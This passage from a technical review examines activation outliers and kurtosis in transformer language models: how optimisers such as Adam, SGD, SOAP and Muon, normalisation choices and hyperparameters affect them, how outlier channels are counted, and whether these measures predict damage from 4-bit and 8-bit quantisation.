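Because of the rotations, kurtosis can be measured either in the stream's coordinates or in the computation basis, the coordinates of the input a block receives after the rotation.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis in the computation basis |
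|---|---|---|
| No rotation | Far above 3 | Same coordinates as the stream |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | Similar to the unrotated model |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

The rounding hypothesis predicts outliers in the residual stream, because the model adds updates of different sizes there. But in the shared version, outliers appeared only in the computation basis. The coordinates of this basis match the rows and columns of the stored weight matrices, and Adam is sensitive to those coordinates.

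To see why, suppose a block reads the residual stream through a rotation R and then a weight matrix M, so that the combined matrix is RM. If G is the gradient with respect to RM, the gradient with respect to M is RᵀG. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes M by −ηRᵀG, where η is the learning rate, so the combined matrix changes by −ηRRᵀG = −ηG, as it would without the rotation. Adam first divides each entry of RᵀG by that entry's typical size, so R no longer cancels and the change in the combined matrix depends on the rotation.

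For example, take two weights with a steady gradient of (10, 0.1). SGD changes almost only the first weight, while Adam changes both by the same amount. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (7.1, 7.0). Adam again takes equal steps along both new axes, but this now moves only the first weight in the original coordinates.

In the independent version, each layer can favour some of its own coordinates, but the next layer reads through a different rotation, so the effect doesn't build up. Large outliers therefore seem to require many layers working in the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam only provisionally, because they had reached this conclusion by elimination and had not trained a model without Adam.

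### Adam against SGD

A model with 12 million parameters, trained on a synthetic collection of children's stories called TinyStories, allows a direct comparison of Adam and SGD. With Adam, excess kurtosis in the residual stream passes 100 by the end of training. With SGD and momentum, which smooths the gradient over recent steps but doesn't scale each weight's update separately, kurtosis stays near 0. The SGD model reaches the same loss as the Adam model but takes about 16 times as many steps, so neither poor learning nor short training can explain its lack of outliers.

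This is strong evidence that Adam causes outliers in that model, but weaker evidence that Adam is the only cause in large ones. The model has about a thousandth of the parameters of Pythia-12B and was trained on stories much simpler than web text. Larger models may also develop outliers for purposes that don't arise in a small model trained on simple text, such as favouring frequent words. Repeating the test with billions of parameters would be very expensive if SGD again took 16 times as many steps.

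Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained a model about ten times larger on web text. Final kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with SGD. RMSProp divides each gradient by its typical size but has no momentum, so this division is enough to produce outliers. However, the SGD model made the worst predictions, so it may have had fewer outliers partly because it had learned less.

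Kaul and colleagues avoided this problem with OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before Adam computes its statistics. It keeps Adam's rescaling but applies it along axes unrelated to the channels. Changing softmax to let attention heads attend to nothing did not remove the outliers by itself, but combined with OrthoAdam it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model's predictions worse.

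He and colleagues instead compared the optimisers on a task where SGD converges about as fast as Adam, training a 15-million-parameter network without attention to classify small images. Kurtosis was always higher with Adam, peaking near 40 in some layers. With SGD and normalisation layers, kurtosis fell during training. Slow learning therefore can't be the general reason why SGD produces fewer outliers, although a kurtosis of 40 is modest compared with the values in language models.

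### Removing the normalisation layers

The early work on BERT suggested that LayerNorm's learned scales and biases cause outliers. He et al. tested this in 130-million-parameter language models by comparing LayerNorm, RMSNorm and a version of RMSNorm with no learned parameters, and by placing LayerNorm after the blocks as well as before them. All the models developed outliers, and the one without learned parameters had the highest kurtosis, so learned scales are not necessary for outliers to form.

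He and colleagues then removed the usual normalisation layers. Doing this alone makes training slow and unstable, so their "Outlier Protected" block compensates in other ways. It multiplies each update by a small number before adding it to the stream. It also limits attention scores, usually by normalising the query and key vectors that produce them, so that a token doesn't attend to only one other token. Where necessary, it rescales the input to the feed-forward activation function.

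At 1.2 billion parameters, the new block and the standard one both reached a perplexity of 13.9. The new block's peak kurtosis was lower in every layer, in some by a factor of more than 100, and never went much above 20. In a run of 90 billion tokens at the same size, its kurtosis stayed at least ten times lower than the standard block's. At 7 billion parameters, its average kurtosis over layers peaked below 10, while the standard model's passed 600.

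The block changes several things at once, so its success doesn't show how much is due to removing normalisation. Restoring a single normalisation layer just before the output raised kurtosis in the last few blocks but barely changed it in the earlier ones. Shrinking the updates in an otherwise standard model lowered its peak kurtosis about tenfold and raised perplexity by 0.2. Removing normalisation and shrinking the updates therefore both seem to contribute.

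He et al. trained the new block with AdamW and got only mild outliers, so Adam doesn't produce extreme ones in every architecture.

### Learning rate, epsilon and SOAP

Even with AdamW and standard blocks, the settings matter. At each step Adam changes a weight by

−ηm / (√v + ε),

where m is the running average of its gradient and √v is the gradient's typical size. The constant ε (epsilon) is normally tiny and prevents division by zero. If ε is much larger than √v, the step becomes about −ηm/ε, which is proportional to the gradient, as in SGD. A larger ε therefore weakens Adam's rescaling for weights with small gradients. With a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ cuts the step from 0.99η to 0.09η.

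In the 130-million-parameter models, kurtosis fell steadily as He and colleagues raised ε from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, and values below 3 × 10⁻⁴ did not slow training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, however, an ε of 10⁻⁵ slowed learning significantly, though it kept peak kurtosis below 10.

Lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 also reduced kurtosis, without slowing convergence in the small models. He et al. give a possible reason by writing the change in kurtosis at each update as a series in powers of the learning rate η. They find that the terms in η² and higher powers drive the increase. If η falls to a third, a term in η² falls to a ninth at each step. Moving the weights the same distance takes three times as many steps, so the term's total contribution falls to a third.

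SOAP, a newer optimiser, makes a larger difference. It tracks the main directions of each weight matrix's gradients, rotates the gradients into those directions, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. It therefore still rescales its updates, but along those directions rather than the channel axes. He et al. compared settings in 125-million-parameter models trained on about 12 billion tokens. The table gives final kurtosis averaged over layers, and each row keeps the changes above it, except that SOAP returns to the original ε.

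| Setting | Standard block | Outlier Protected block |
|---|---|---|
| Default AdamW | 25.6 | 3.6 |
| No dropout | 46.7 | 7.1 |
| Learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 61.4 | 12.0 |
| ε raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ | 43.6 | 6.0 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 5.1 | 1.2 |

Perplexity at normal precision improved with every row, falling from 16.00 to 14.80 for the standard block. Prediction improved both with changes that increased outliers and with changes that reduced them, so good predictions don't depend on extreme outliers at this model size.

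In the runs that varied batch size, AdamW always produced outliers and SOAP never produced large ones, so batch size doesn't explain the difference between the optimisers.

### Similar tokens and high kurtosis

He and colleagues also derive an identity that connects channel-RMS kurtosis to how similar the tokens' vectors are. Let X be a table of n tokens and d channels, scaled so that its average squared entry is 1. Define S = XXᵀ/d, which compares tokens, and F = XᵀX/n, which compares channels. The two matrices contain the same total information about squared products, because trace(XᵀXXᵀX) = trace(XXᵀXXᵀ). Rearranging gives

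K + (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Fᵢⱼ² = d × (average of all the squared entries of S).

Here K is the kurtosis, and the second term measures how strongly different channels vary together. If normalisation gives every token the same length, the entries of S are cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

Since the second term can't be negative, K is at most d times the average squared similarity. In a stream of 2,048 channels, a kurtosis of 1,000 requires an average squared similarity of at least 0.49, or typical similarities of about 0.7. Consistent with this, kurtosis and similarity rose and fell together over training in the standard models trained with Adam, and the layer with the highest kurtosis also had the most similar tokens.

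The identity doesn't show that similarity causes outliers, because an outlier can also make tokens similar. If one channel holds 90% of every token's squared length and always has the same sign, any two tokens have a similarity of at least 0.8, whatever the other channels contain.

High similarity isn't enough for high kurtosis either. Rotating the activations leaves every entry of S unchanged, so it only changes how the fixed total is split between K and the channel correlations. Models trained with SOAP had more similar tokens than models trained with Adam, but nearly all the extra similarity went into channel correlations, and K stayed low.

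### A run of one trillion tokens

Most of these experiments are short by modern pretraining standards. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer run, in which a Llama-style model with 1.4 billion parameters was trained on 1 trillion tokens. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is about 250,000 updates, far more than the few thousand after which outliers appeared in Pythia-12B.

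The method combines the Muon optimiser, a normalisation layer with one learned scale instead of one per channel, and an extra learned matrix next to the embeddings at the model's input and output. Muon factors the smoothed gradient matrix as UΣVᵀ and uses UVᵀ as the update, which makes the update equally strong in every direction the gradient contains. Rotating the gradient matrix rotates the update in the same way, so Muon doesn't favour the channel axes. Adam still trains the embeddings because Muon would be slower there, and the extra matrix can spread any outliers the embeddings develop across many channels.

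To see which parts matter, Park and colleagues trained each of these versions on 100 billion tokens:

| Main optimiser | Embedding optimiser | Normalisation scales | Extra matrix | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | One per channel | No | 1,819 |
| Muon | Adam | One per channel | No | 1,575 |
| Muon | Adam | One per channel | Yes | 703 |
| Muon | Muon | One per channel | No | 361 |
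| Muon | Adam | Single | No | 67 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | Yes | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam in the main weight matrices had little effect by itself. Removing the per-channel scales caused the largest drop of any single change, which is surprising because removing them didn't prevent outliers in the models that Elhage and colleagues or Kaul and colleagues trained with Adam. The simplest explanation is that several parts of training can each favour the channel axes, so outliers can still form when one is removed. The value of 361 when Muon also trained the embeddings suggests that Adam isn't the only source.

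In the full run, kurtosis stayed close to zero, whereas a model trained with Adam for the same length developed large outliers. Muon added about 2% to training time. The outlier-free model averaged 44.4% accuracy on ten tests and the Adam model averaged 45.9%, so preventing outliers may have slightly reduced accuracy at normal precision. With 4-bit weights and activations, the outlier-free model scored 35.7% and the Adam model 26.5%.

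The Adam model may have been unusually prone to outliers. Its learning rate was 0.005, five times what He and colleagues used for models of similar size, and they found that higher rates produce more outliers. This could exaggerate the difference between the two models, but it wouldn't explain why kurtosis stayed near zero in the new model.

Park and colleagues also found that the new model had no massive activations but still directed much of its attention to the first token, so attention sinks don't require massive activations. In the Adam model, a few large channels pushed the attention scores of most other tokens far below zero. The new model achieved the same concentration with more balanced scores and magnitudes spread over many channels. This works because softmax depends only on differences between scores.

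### Kurtosis as an early warning

If kurtosis rises before training fails, engineers could use it to stop a bad run early. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give an example from a model that used 8-bit arithmetic even inside attention. They tracked per-token kurtosis in the query, key and value vectors, which normally grows more and more slowly. (Their printed formula divides by the variance of the squared activations, which would make the result fall as outliers grew. The plotted curves presumably use the usual denominator.)

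| Warning sign in the failed run | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Kurtosis leaves its usual trend | 3 |
| Gradients begin to spike consistently | 12 |
| Loss diverges | 15 |

The first sign of failure was abnormal growth in kurtosis, which appeared after a fifth of the tokens the run processed before failing. This is a single example, and the researchers recognised the growth as abnormal by comparing it with other runs. An automatic alarm would need a threshold and evidence of how often healthy runs cross it.

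Their other failed runs show that outliers can also emerge late in training. The Outlier Protected block, which worked well in the earlier experiments, diverged early under the same 8-bit arithmetic because the learned scales on its queries and keys grew out of control. Fixing those scales kept the model stable until about 42 billion tokens, when the learning rate began its final decline. Kurtosis then rose, mostly in the later layers, and the loss diverged. Normalising each block's output before adding it to the residual stream solved the problem. In the experiments by He and colleagues, a lower learning rate throughout training reduced outliers, but here lowering it at the end coincided with new ones, so a test that stops before the final decline could miss them.

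Kurtosis can also fall while a model becomes harder to quantise. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) measured the excess kurtosis of weights at 16 checkpoints. It rose from 1.2 to 27.9 over the first two phases of training, then declined in the third while the damage from 4-bit rounding rose sharply. This doesn't rule out a build-up of outliers as the cause, although the paper concludes that it does. Park and colleagues' explanation concerns activations, whose outliers can develop on a different schedule from the weights'. The correlation between weight kurtosis and rounding damage in the third phase was also weak, at −0.26. The result does show that low weight kurtosis doesn't guarantee that 4-bit rounding will work.

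### Which changes delay outliers, and which prevent them?

A change that lowers the whole kurtosis curve also makes it cross a fixed threshold later, or not at all. For example, if kurtosis grows by 10 per billion tokens, it reaches 50 after about 5 billion tokens. At half that rate, it takes about 10 billion, even if outliers begin to form at the same step. The published comparisons mostly report peaks and final values, so they rarely distinguish a later start from slower growth.

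| Change | Effect on kurtosis | Longest language-model test |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate or larger ε | Lower peak | About 12 billion tokens |
| SOAP | Much lower peak in standard blocks | About 12 billion tokens |
| Outlier Protected block | Slower rise and much lower peak | 90 billion tokens |
| Normalised block outputs and fixed query and key scales | Slow growth, at much lower values | 420 billion tokens |
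| SGD | No clear rise | Models of 12 and about 130 million parameters |
| Muon, single-scale normalisation and extra embedding matrix | Stays near zero | 1 trillion tokens |

The Outlier Protected block provides the clearest evidence of a delay. Its kurtosis was especially low early in training, when the standard model's was already high, but usually kept rising until the end of the run. The block may therefore postpone larger outliers rather than prevent them. Only the combination in the last row has kept kurtosis near zero for as long as a production model is typically trained, and Park and colleagues tested it at one model size.

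## How many privileged channels does a model have, and how far does the answer depend on the metric?

Published counts of outlier channels range from none to 60 in a single layer. Some of this variation comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from the counting rules, which can produce very different counts for the same activations.

| Source and model | Where | What counts | Count |
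|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, 200M model | A typical layer, 1,280 channels wide | Channels with any value above 6 | 20–60 |
| Macocco and colleagues, eight models of 7–14B | Last layer, 3,584–5,120 channels wide | Channels in the top 1% on at least half of inputs | 4–38 |
| Macocco and colleagues, the same models | Last layer | Massive activations | 0 |
| Sun and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B | One layer, 4,096 channels wide | Massive activations | Up to 4, in two channels |
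| *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, small models including Pythia-410M | Sink token | Leading sink channels | 1–3 |

(The text by Macocco and colleagues gives 36 as the highest count, but their table lists 38 for Qwen-14B.)

The first rule is the loosest because a channel needs only one large value in the test batch of 131,072 tokens. A Gaussian channel with a standard deviation of 1.5 exceeds 6 about once in 16,000 tokens, so it would almost certainly qualify in this batch but would have only a 6% chance in a batch of 1,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues found similar results with other thresholds, so the outliers are real, but the count depends partly on how much text they used.

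The method may also partly explain the zero in the third row. Macocco and colleagues recorded one vector per text fragment, at the last token of the context. If they used the same vectors to look for massive activations, they would have missed any at the first token, where these usually occur. The last layers tend to cancel massive activations, so even a search at every token might have found none.

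The number of privileged channels in a model depends on whether a channel must be large at one token or at many to count. In LLaMA2-7B, two channels carry massive activations, and ten others meet the outlier rule from *LLM.int8()*.

### A layer with outliers of equal size

We can see how the rules behave on a made-up layer where we know the right answer. It has 1,000 channels. At every token, k of them have magnitude about 20 and the rest about 1, with very slight variation between tokens to break ties.

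| Measure | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel-RMS kurtosis | 82 | 64 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| Max-to-median ratio | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Isolation among the 15 largest channels | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Channels above magnitude 6 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| Channels above six times the mean | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Channels under the top-1% rule | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Massive activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

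For k = 10, the kurtosis is 1,000 × (10 × 20⁴ + 990) / (10 × 20² + 990)², or about 64. As k grows, the kurtosis falls while the max-to-median ratio stays the same.

The six-times-mean rule works until the outliers raise the mean too far. With k outliers of magnitude 20, the layer's mean is 1 + 0.019k and the threshold is 6 + 0.114k. The threshold passes 20 between k = 122 and k = 123, so adding the 123rd outlier reduces the count from 122 to zero. The top-1% rule fails earlier, because more than 20 similar outliers keep one another out of the top 1%.

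The fixed threshold of 6 gives the right count in every column, but only because the ordinary channels have magnitude 1.

Dividing the width by the kurtosis gives an effective number of channels, which is 12, 16, 105 and 204 for the four columns. This number is a good estimate of k in the last two columns, where the outliers account for about 98% or more of the layer's squared activation. It is a poor estimate for k = 1 because the single outlier accounts for only 29%.

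### One extreme entry among a million

The second example has 1,000 tokens and 1,000 channels. All the activations are standard Gaussian samples except one, which has the value 1,000. The table also shows the results without the token that contains that value.

| Measure | All tokens | Without the extreme token |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per-token kurtosis | 4 | 3 |
| Channel-RMS kurtosis | 250 | 1 |
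| Pooled excess kurtosis | 250,000 | 0 |
| Max-to-median ratio, averaged over tokens | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Max-to-median ratio, whole layer | 1,500 | 7 |
| Massive activations | 1 | 0 |
| Channels with any value above 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Channels above six times the mean | 0 | 0 |
| Channels under the top-1% rule | 0 | 0 |

The three versions of kurtosis differ because they average at different stages. The extreme token has a kurtosis of about 998, but averaging over 1,000 tokens reduces its contribution to about 1. For channel-RMS kurtosis, the affected channel has a mean square of about 1,001, while the others are near 1. The average of these mean squares is 2 and the average of their squares is about 1,003, so the kurtosis is 1,003/2², or about 250. Pooling compares the extreme activation with all one million activations, which gives it the most influence.

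A channel with magnitude 31.6 at every token has the same root-mean-square as the channel with a single extreme entry, so it would also give a channel-RMS kurtosis of about 250. The six-times-mean rule would count the first channel but not the second. Reporting both kurtosis and a count would distinguish the two cases.

### Should the first token be included?

In most models, the extreme token in this example would be the first one, so whether a layer seems to have a dominant channel can depend on whether that token is included. Raman and colleagues remove massive activations before they look for outlier channels, while *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* measures only the sink token.

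Dropping the first position doesn't always remove the massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) examines Mistral-7B with and without the special marker that normally opens a text. Without the marker, the massive activations appear at the first full stop instead of at the first token. With the marker at the start, they appear at the marker and not at the full stop. If the marker comes after the full stop, they appear at both. A study that drops only the first token would therefore remove them when the marker opens the text but keep them when there is no marker, and might mistake this effect of text preparation for a difference between models.

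Finding the extreme tokens by magnitude and reporting each measure with and without them is safer. These tokens matter less for per-token kurtosis averaged over long sequences. In the 1,280-channel model that Elhage and colleagues tested, a token's kurtosis can be at most 1,280, so the first token in one of their 1,024-token sequences could raise the average by no more than about 1.25. That is too little to explain averages far above 3.

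### What does a falling count or kurtosis mean?

Nrusimha and colleagues found that the share of outlier channels in their one-billion-parameter model rose quickly, fell gradually and then levelled off. The fall suggests that some outliers disappeared, but it could also come from a rise in the threshold, which they set at six times the mean. Suppose a layer of 1,920 channels has ten channels at 20 times the typical size and 30 at eight times. The threshold is 7.2 times the typical size, so all 40 count as outliers. If the ten largest then grow to 100 times the typical size, the threshold rises to 9.8 and the count drops to ten, although no channel has shrunk. Plotting the threshold next to the count would show which explanation applies.

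The top-1% count for Pythia-12B also fell, from 42 at step 5,000 to 22 at step 16,000. Crowding probably didn't cause the drop, because that layer has room for 51 channels that are extreme on every input. But the cut-off is a percentile of all the activations, so a channel can drop out of the count because others grew. The published table gives only the number of channels shared with the final set, so it doesn't identify the channels that dropped out or show whether they shrank.

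Kurtosis is just as ambiguous. In the layer of 1,000 channels, it falls from 64 to about 9.6 if 90 more channels become as large as the ten outliers, and by about the same amount if the ten outliers shrink from 20 to 6.5 times the typical size. The max-to-median ratio distinguishes these cases, since it stays at 20 in the first and falls to 6.5 in the second.

Kurtosis can also fall because the outliers become more equal. With one channel at 100 and nine at 20, kurtosis is about 477. If the nine also grow to 100, it drops to 98, although the layer's activations are now much more extreme. He et al. observed that kurtosis can both rise and fall during training. A decline alone doesn't show that a model has become easier to quantise.

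### What would make a count meaningful?

A rotated control shows how many channels a rule would find if no axis were special. Elhage and colleagues used one for kurtosis, but counts can also be compared before and after a random rotation of the activations. In the layer with ten outliers, if the outliers' signs vary at random between tokens, the six-times-mean and top-1% rules find none after rotation, so the original count of ten came from alignment with the axes.

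With a fixed threshold, rotation can instead raise the count. It spreads the large values over all 1,000 channels and gives each a typical size of about 2.2. Over 1,000 tokens, most channels will exceed 6 at least once. Far more channels would then count as outliers, even though none stands out in the rotated basis. A researcher who uses a fixed threshold should therefore compare the whole distribution of channel sizes before and after rotation, as well as the counts.

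Sorting the channels by magnitude shows whether the count depends on the threshold. If three channels are near 400 and the next is at 20, thresholds of 50, 100 and 200 all give a count of three. If the largest is 400 and each channel after it is 10% smaller than the one before, the same thresholds give 20, 14 and 7. Pythia-410M has a clear gap by the end of training, so it is reasonable to say that it has three dominant sink channels.

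The 51-million-parameter model in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* has no such gap, and its largest channel doesn't stand out from the other large channels in other ways either. Its learned normalisation scale is 0.69, within the range of 0.65 to 0.84 for the eight largest channels and well below the median of about 1.25 for the rest. The researchers also removed large channels one at a time and multiplied the sink token's gradient by its root-mean-square. The product was 0.94 for the largest channel and between 0.89 and 0.95 for the others. Since these measurements show no clear separation, any count for this model depends on an arbitrary cut-off.

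Ablation tests something else, namely whether the model uses the channels. Macocco and colleagues set all the last-layer outlier channels to zero in each of their eight models:

| Model | Outlier channels | Average standard deviations above the mean magnitude | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 4 | 29.1 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 17.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama-8B | 12 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
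| Stable-12B | 23 | 9.2 | 19.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 9.6 | 4.7 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 8.8 | 17.7 |

Neither the number of outliers nor their size predicts well how much a model depends on them. OPT-13B has the most extreme outliers, but removing them hardly affects its accuracy. The outliers' contributions to the score of the token they favour add up to almost zero, so they seem to cancel out. Removing outliers reduces Mistral-7B's accuracy much less than Stable-12B's, even though Mistral-7B has more of them.

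An ablation needs a comparison with random channels. Raman and colleagues replaced outlier channels with their average values in LLaMA3.2-3B, which has a perplexity of 7.83, and varied the cut-off for the outliers:

| What they replaced | Beyond 6 standard deviations | Beyond 4 | Beyond 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlying normalisation scales | 8.35 | 11.42 | 61.95 |
| Random normalisation scales | 7.83 | 7.91 | 8.04 |
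| Outlying query, key and value channels | 7.84 | 7.92 | 10.97 |
| Random query, key and value channels | 7.83 | 7.84 | 14.04 |

The outlying normalisation scales matter much more than random ones at every cut-off. For the query, key and value weights, however, replacing random channels does more damage than replacing the outliers at the loosest cut-off. Without the comparison with random channels, the rise from 7.83 to 10.97 would have looked like evidence that the outliers were especially important.

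Researchers should remove the channels together, because the leading sink channels in Pythia-410M can partly replace one another. The number of outlier channels can stay nearly the same while the model comes to depend much more on them, as happened in Pythia-12B between step 4,000 and the end of training.

### Do the measures predict quantisation loss?

For engineers, a useful measure should predict how much worse a model gets when they quantise it. Evidence from He and colleagues suggests that kurtosis does this, at least roughly. They trained 125-million-parameter models with three architectures and five training set-ups, then quantised the weights and activations to 8 bits. Across the 15 combinations in their table, the rank correlation between average kurtosis and the rise in perplexity is 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

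Among similar models, kurtosis is much more loosely related to the rise in perplexity after quantisation. Of the four standard models trained with AdamW, the one with the highest kurtosis, 61.4, had the smallest rise, about 44. The model with a kurtosis of 43.6 had the largest, about 201. These rises are noisy, with standard deviations of 11 to 88 over three quantisation runs. Architecture also matters. Perplexity rose by 47 in a standard model with a kurtosis of 25.6, but by only 2 to 4 in two models with a kurtosis of 28.8 and gated attention, which lets attention heads switch off their output. In these experiments, kurtosis could identify models likely to fail badly but could not rank them reliably.

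In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) found no useful relationship when they varied the optimiser. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimisers. For each size, they compared checkpoints with the same loss, so that differences after quantisation would not come from how well the models had learned. They then rounded the weights and inputs of all linear layers to 4 bits. The table shows average accuracy on three tests after rounding.

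| Optimiser | 760M model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| AdamW | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| Scion | 53.7% | Not trained |
| PSGD | 52.1% | Not trained |
| Muon | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| SOAP | 46.2% | Not trained |

Models trained with Shampoo, which rescales gradients along the main directions of each weight matrix, had the highest max-to-median ratios but generally lost the least accuracy after rounding. Models trained with Muon had low ratios but lost a lot of accuracy. In the 760-million-parameter models, neither the ratio nor kurtosis correlated with accuracy after rounding.

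To explain this, Vlassis and colleagues track how rounding errors pass through the network. Let R be the squared size of the error in a module's output, relative to the output itself. For module ℓ, they show that

R_ℓ = A_ℓ + B_ℓ + C_ℓ.

A is the error carried over from earlier modules, B is the error that rounding adds in this module, and C is the interaction between them. An outlier measure mainly predicts B, but A was much larger than B in nearly all the measurements. The ratio A_ℓ / R_(ℓ−1), called the gain, measures how much a module amplifies the error it receives.

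For example, suppose rounding adds 0.01 to R in each of 20 modules and the gain is 1. Ignoring interactions, the final error is 0.20. If a second model has milder outliers and adds only 0.005 per module, but has a gain of 1.1, its final error is higher, at 0.29.

In a linear layer, the gain depends on how much rounding changes the largest amplification the weights can produce, and on how closely the error, compared with the activations, lines up with the directions the weights amplify most. The first factor hardly changed, so alignment accounted for almost all the differences in gain. The linear layers had the highest gain in the Muon model and the lowest in the AdamW and Shampoo models.

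This is good evidence against using an outlier measure to compare optimisers, but it doesn't show that outliers are harmless. The researchers measured the ratio and kurtosis only at the output of the last block, whereas rounding affects the inputs of every linear layer. Outliers in the middle of the network could do damage without appearing at that output. Their alternative, R at the end of the network, predicted accuracy much better, but calculating it means running the quantised model, so it is closer to a direct measurement of the damage than to a forecast.

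How a study measures damage also affects how it ranks models. Among the 500-million-parameter models, the one trained with Shampoo had the highest accuracy after rounding, 55.7%, but also the worst loss, 5.22.

Reducing activation outliers doesn't guarantee that a model will quantise well, because the weights can become harder to quantise. Nrusimha and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens and tested two remedies. One rounds each layer's inputs to 4 bits during training, and the other penalises the kurtosis of each layer's outputs. The table gives perplexity before quantisation and with 4-bit weights and activations, for two ways of quantising the weights. One of these, GPTQ, uses sample text to reduce the quantisation error.

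| Training method | Before weight quantisation | GPTQ | Simple rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.57 | 113,233 | 11,855 |
| Kurtosis penalty | 23.72 | 8,720 | 8,140 |
| Rounded inputs | 24.30 | 25.32 | 27.76 |
| Both | 24.10 | 24.57 | 24.90 |

The first column uses 16-bit activations for the first two methods and 4-bit activations for the others. The kurtosis penalty alone left the model unusable at 4 bits. Rounding the inputs solved most of the problem but made the weights harder to round. The penalty reduced that side effect. Measuring only the activations would not reveal this trade-off.

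### What do the comparisons of Adam and Muon show?

The poor results for Muon are compatible with the trillion-token run by Park and colleagues, in which a Muon model was much easier to quantise than an Adam model. That Muon model also had single-scale normalisation and an extra embedding matrix, and in Park and colleagues' shorter runs, switching the main weight matrices to Muon had little effect by itself. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the optimiser's contribution has to be separated from that of the architecture.

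*S2D* (2026) also reports large activation outliers with both AdamW and Muon. Its method, selective spectral decay, suppresses them during fine-tuning or afterwards, and the resulting models perform better with 4-bit weights and activations. This supports the view that outliers contribute to the damage from quantization. But the method works by changing the weights' spectrum, so it could also change how much the layers amplify rounding errors.

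A 2026 comparison of Adam and Muon in fine-tuning should not count as evidence for either side. *Advancing Model Refinement* originally reported that Muon made a three-billion-parameter Llama model more robust to quantisation on six of eight tests. According to a correction in the second version, the training software had replaced both optimisers with AdamW. The paper now warns against relying on the result.

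The corrected study is still a useful warning against reading much into small differences. The paper had linked Muon's apparent advantage to activation kurtosis, but kurtosis was about 150 and differed between the groups by at most 2.6. The study also quantised only the weights, so activation outliers could not have caused rounding errors in the activations. According to the correction, quantising the same model repeatedly can change its test scores by several points, more than most of the reported differences.

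### Which measure suits which question?

The worked examples and ablations suggest using different measures for different purposes. For the hidden layer of a SwiGLU block, where the basis is already privileged, the useful measure is how selectively each unit responds.

| Question | Measure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the residual stream aligned with its axes? | Per-token kurtosis | Rotate the activations at random; the value should fall to about 3 |
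| Which channels are large at many tokens? | Mean or median magnitude of each channel | Try several thresholds and leave out sink tokens |
| Does a massive activation occur at a few tokens? | Max-to-median ratio at each token | Record the token and channel, with and without a start marker |
| Do a few channels stand apart from the rest? | Sorted magnitudes and isolation | See whether the count changes with the threshold |
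| How many channels hold most of the activation? | Width divided by channel-RMS kurtosis | Check the largest channels' share of the squared activation |
| Are the outliers growing during training? | Largest activation and median, plotted separately | Follow channel numbers as well as magnitudes |
| Does a SwiGLU hidden unit respond to only a few tokens? | Kurtosis of that unit's activation over tokens | Use enough text to include rare tokens |
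| Does the model depend on the outliers? | Loss or accuracy after removing them together | Remove the same number of random channels |
| How much will quantisation harm the model? | Loss and accuracy of the quantised model | Repeat the quantisation and use the intended number format |
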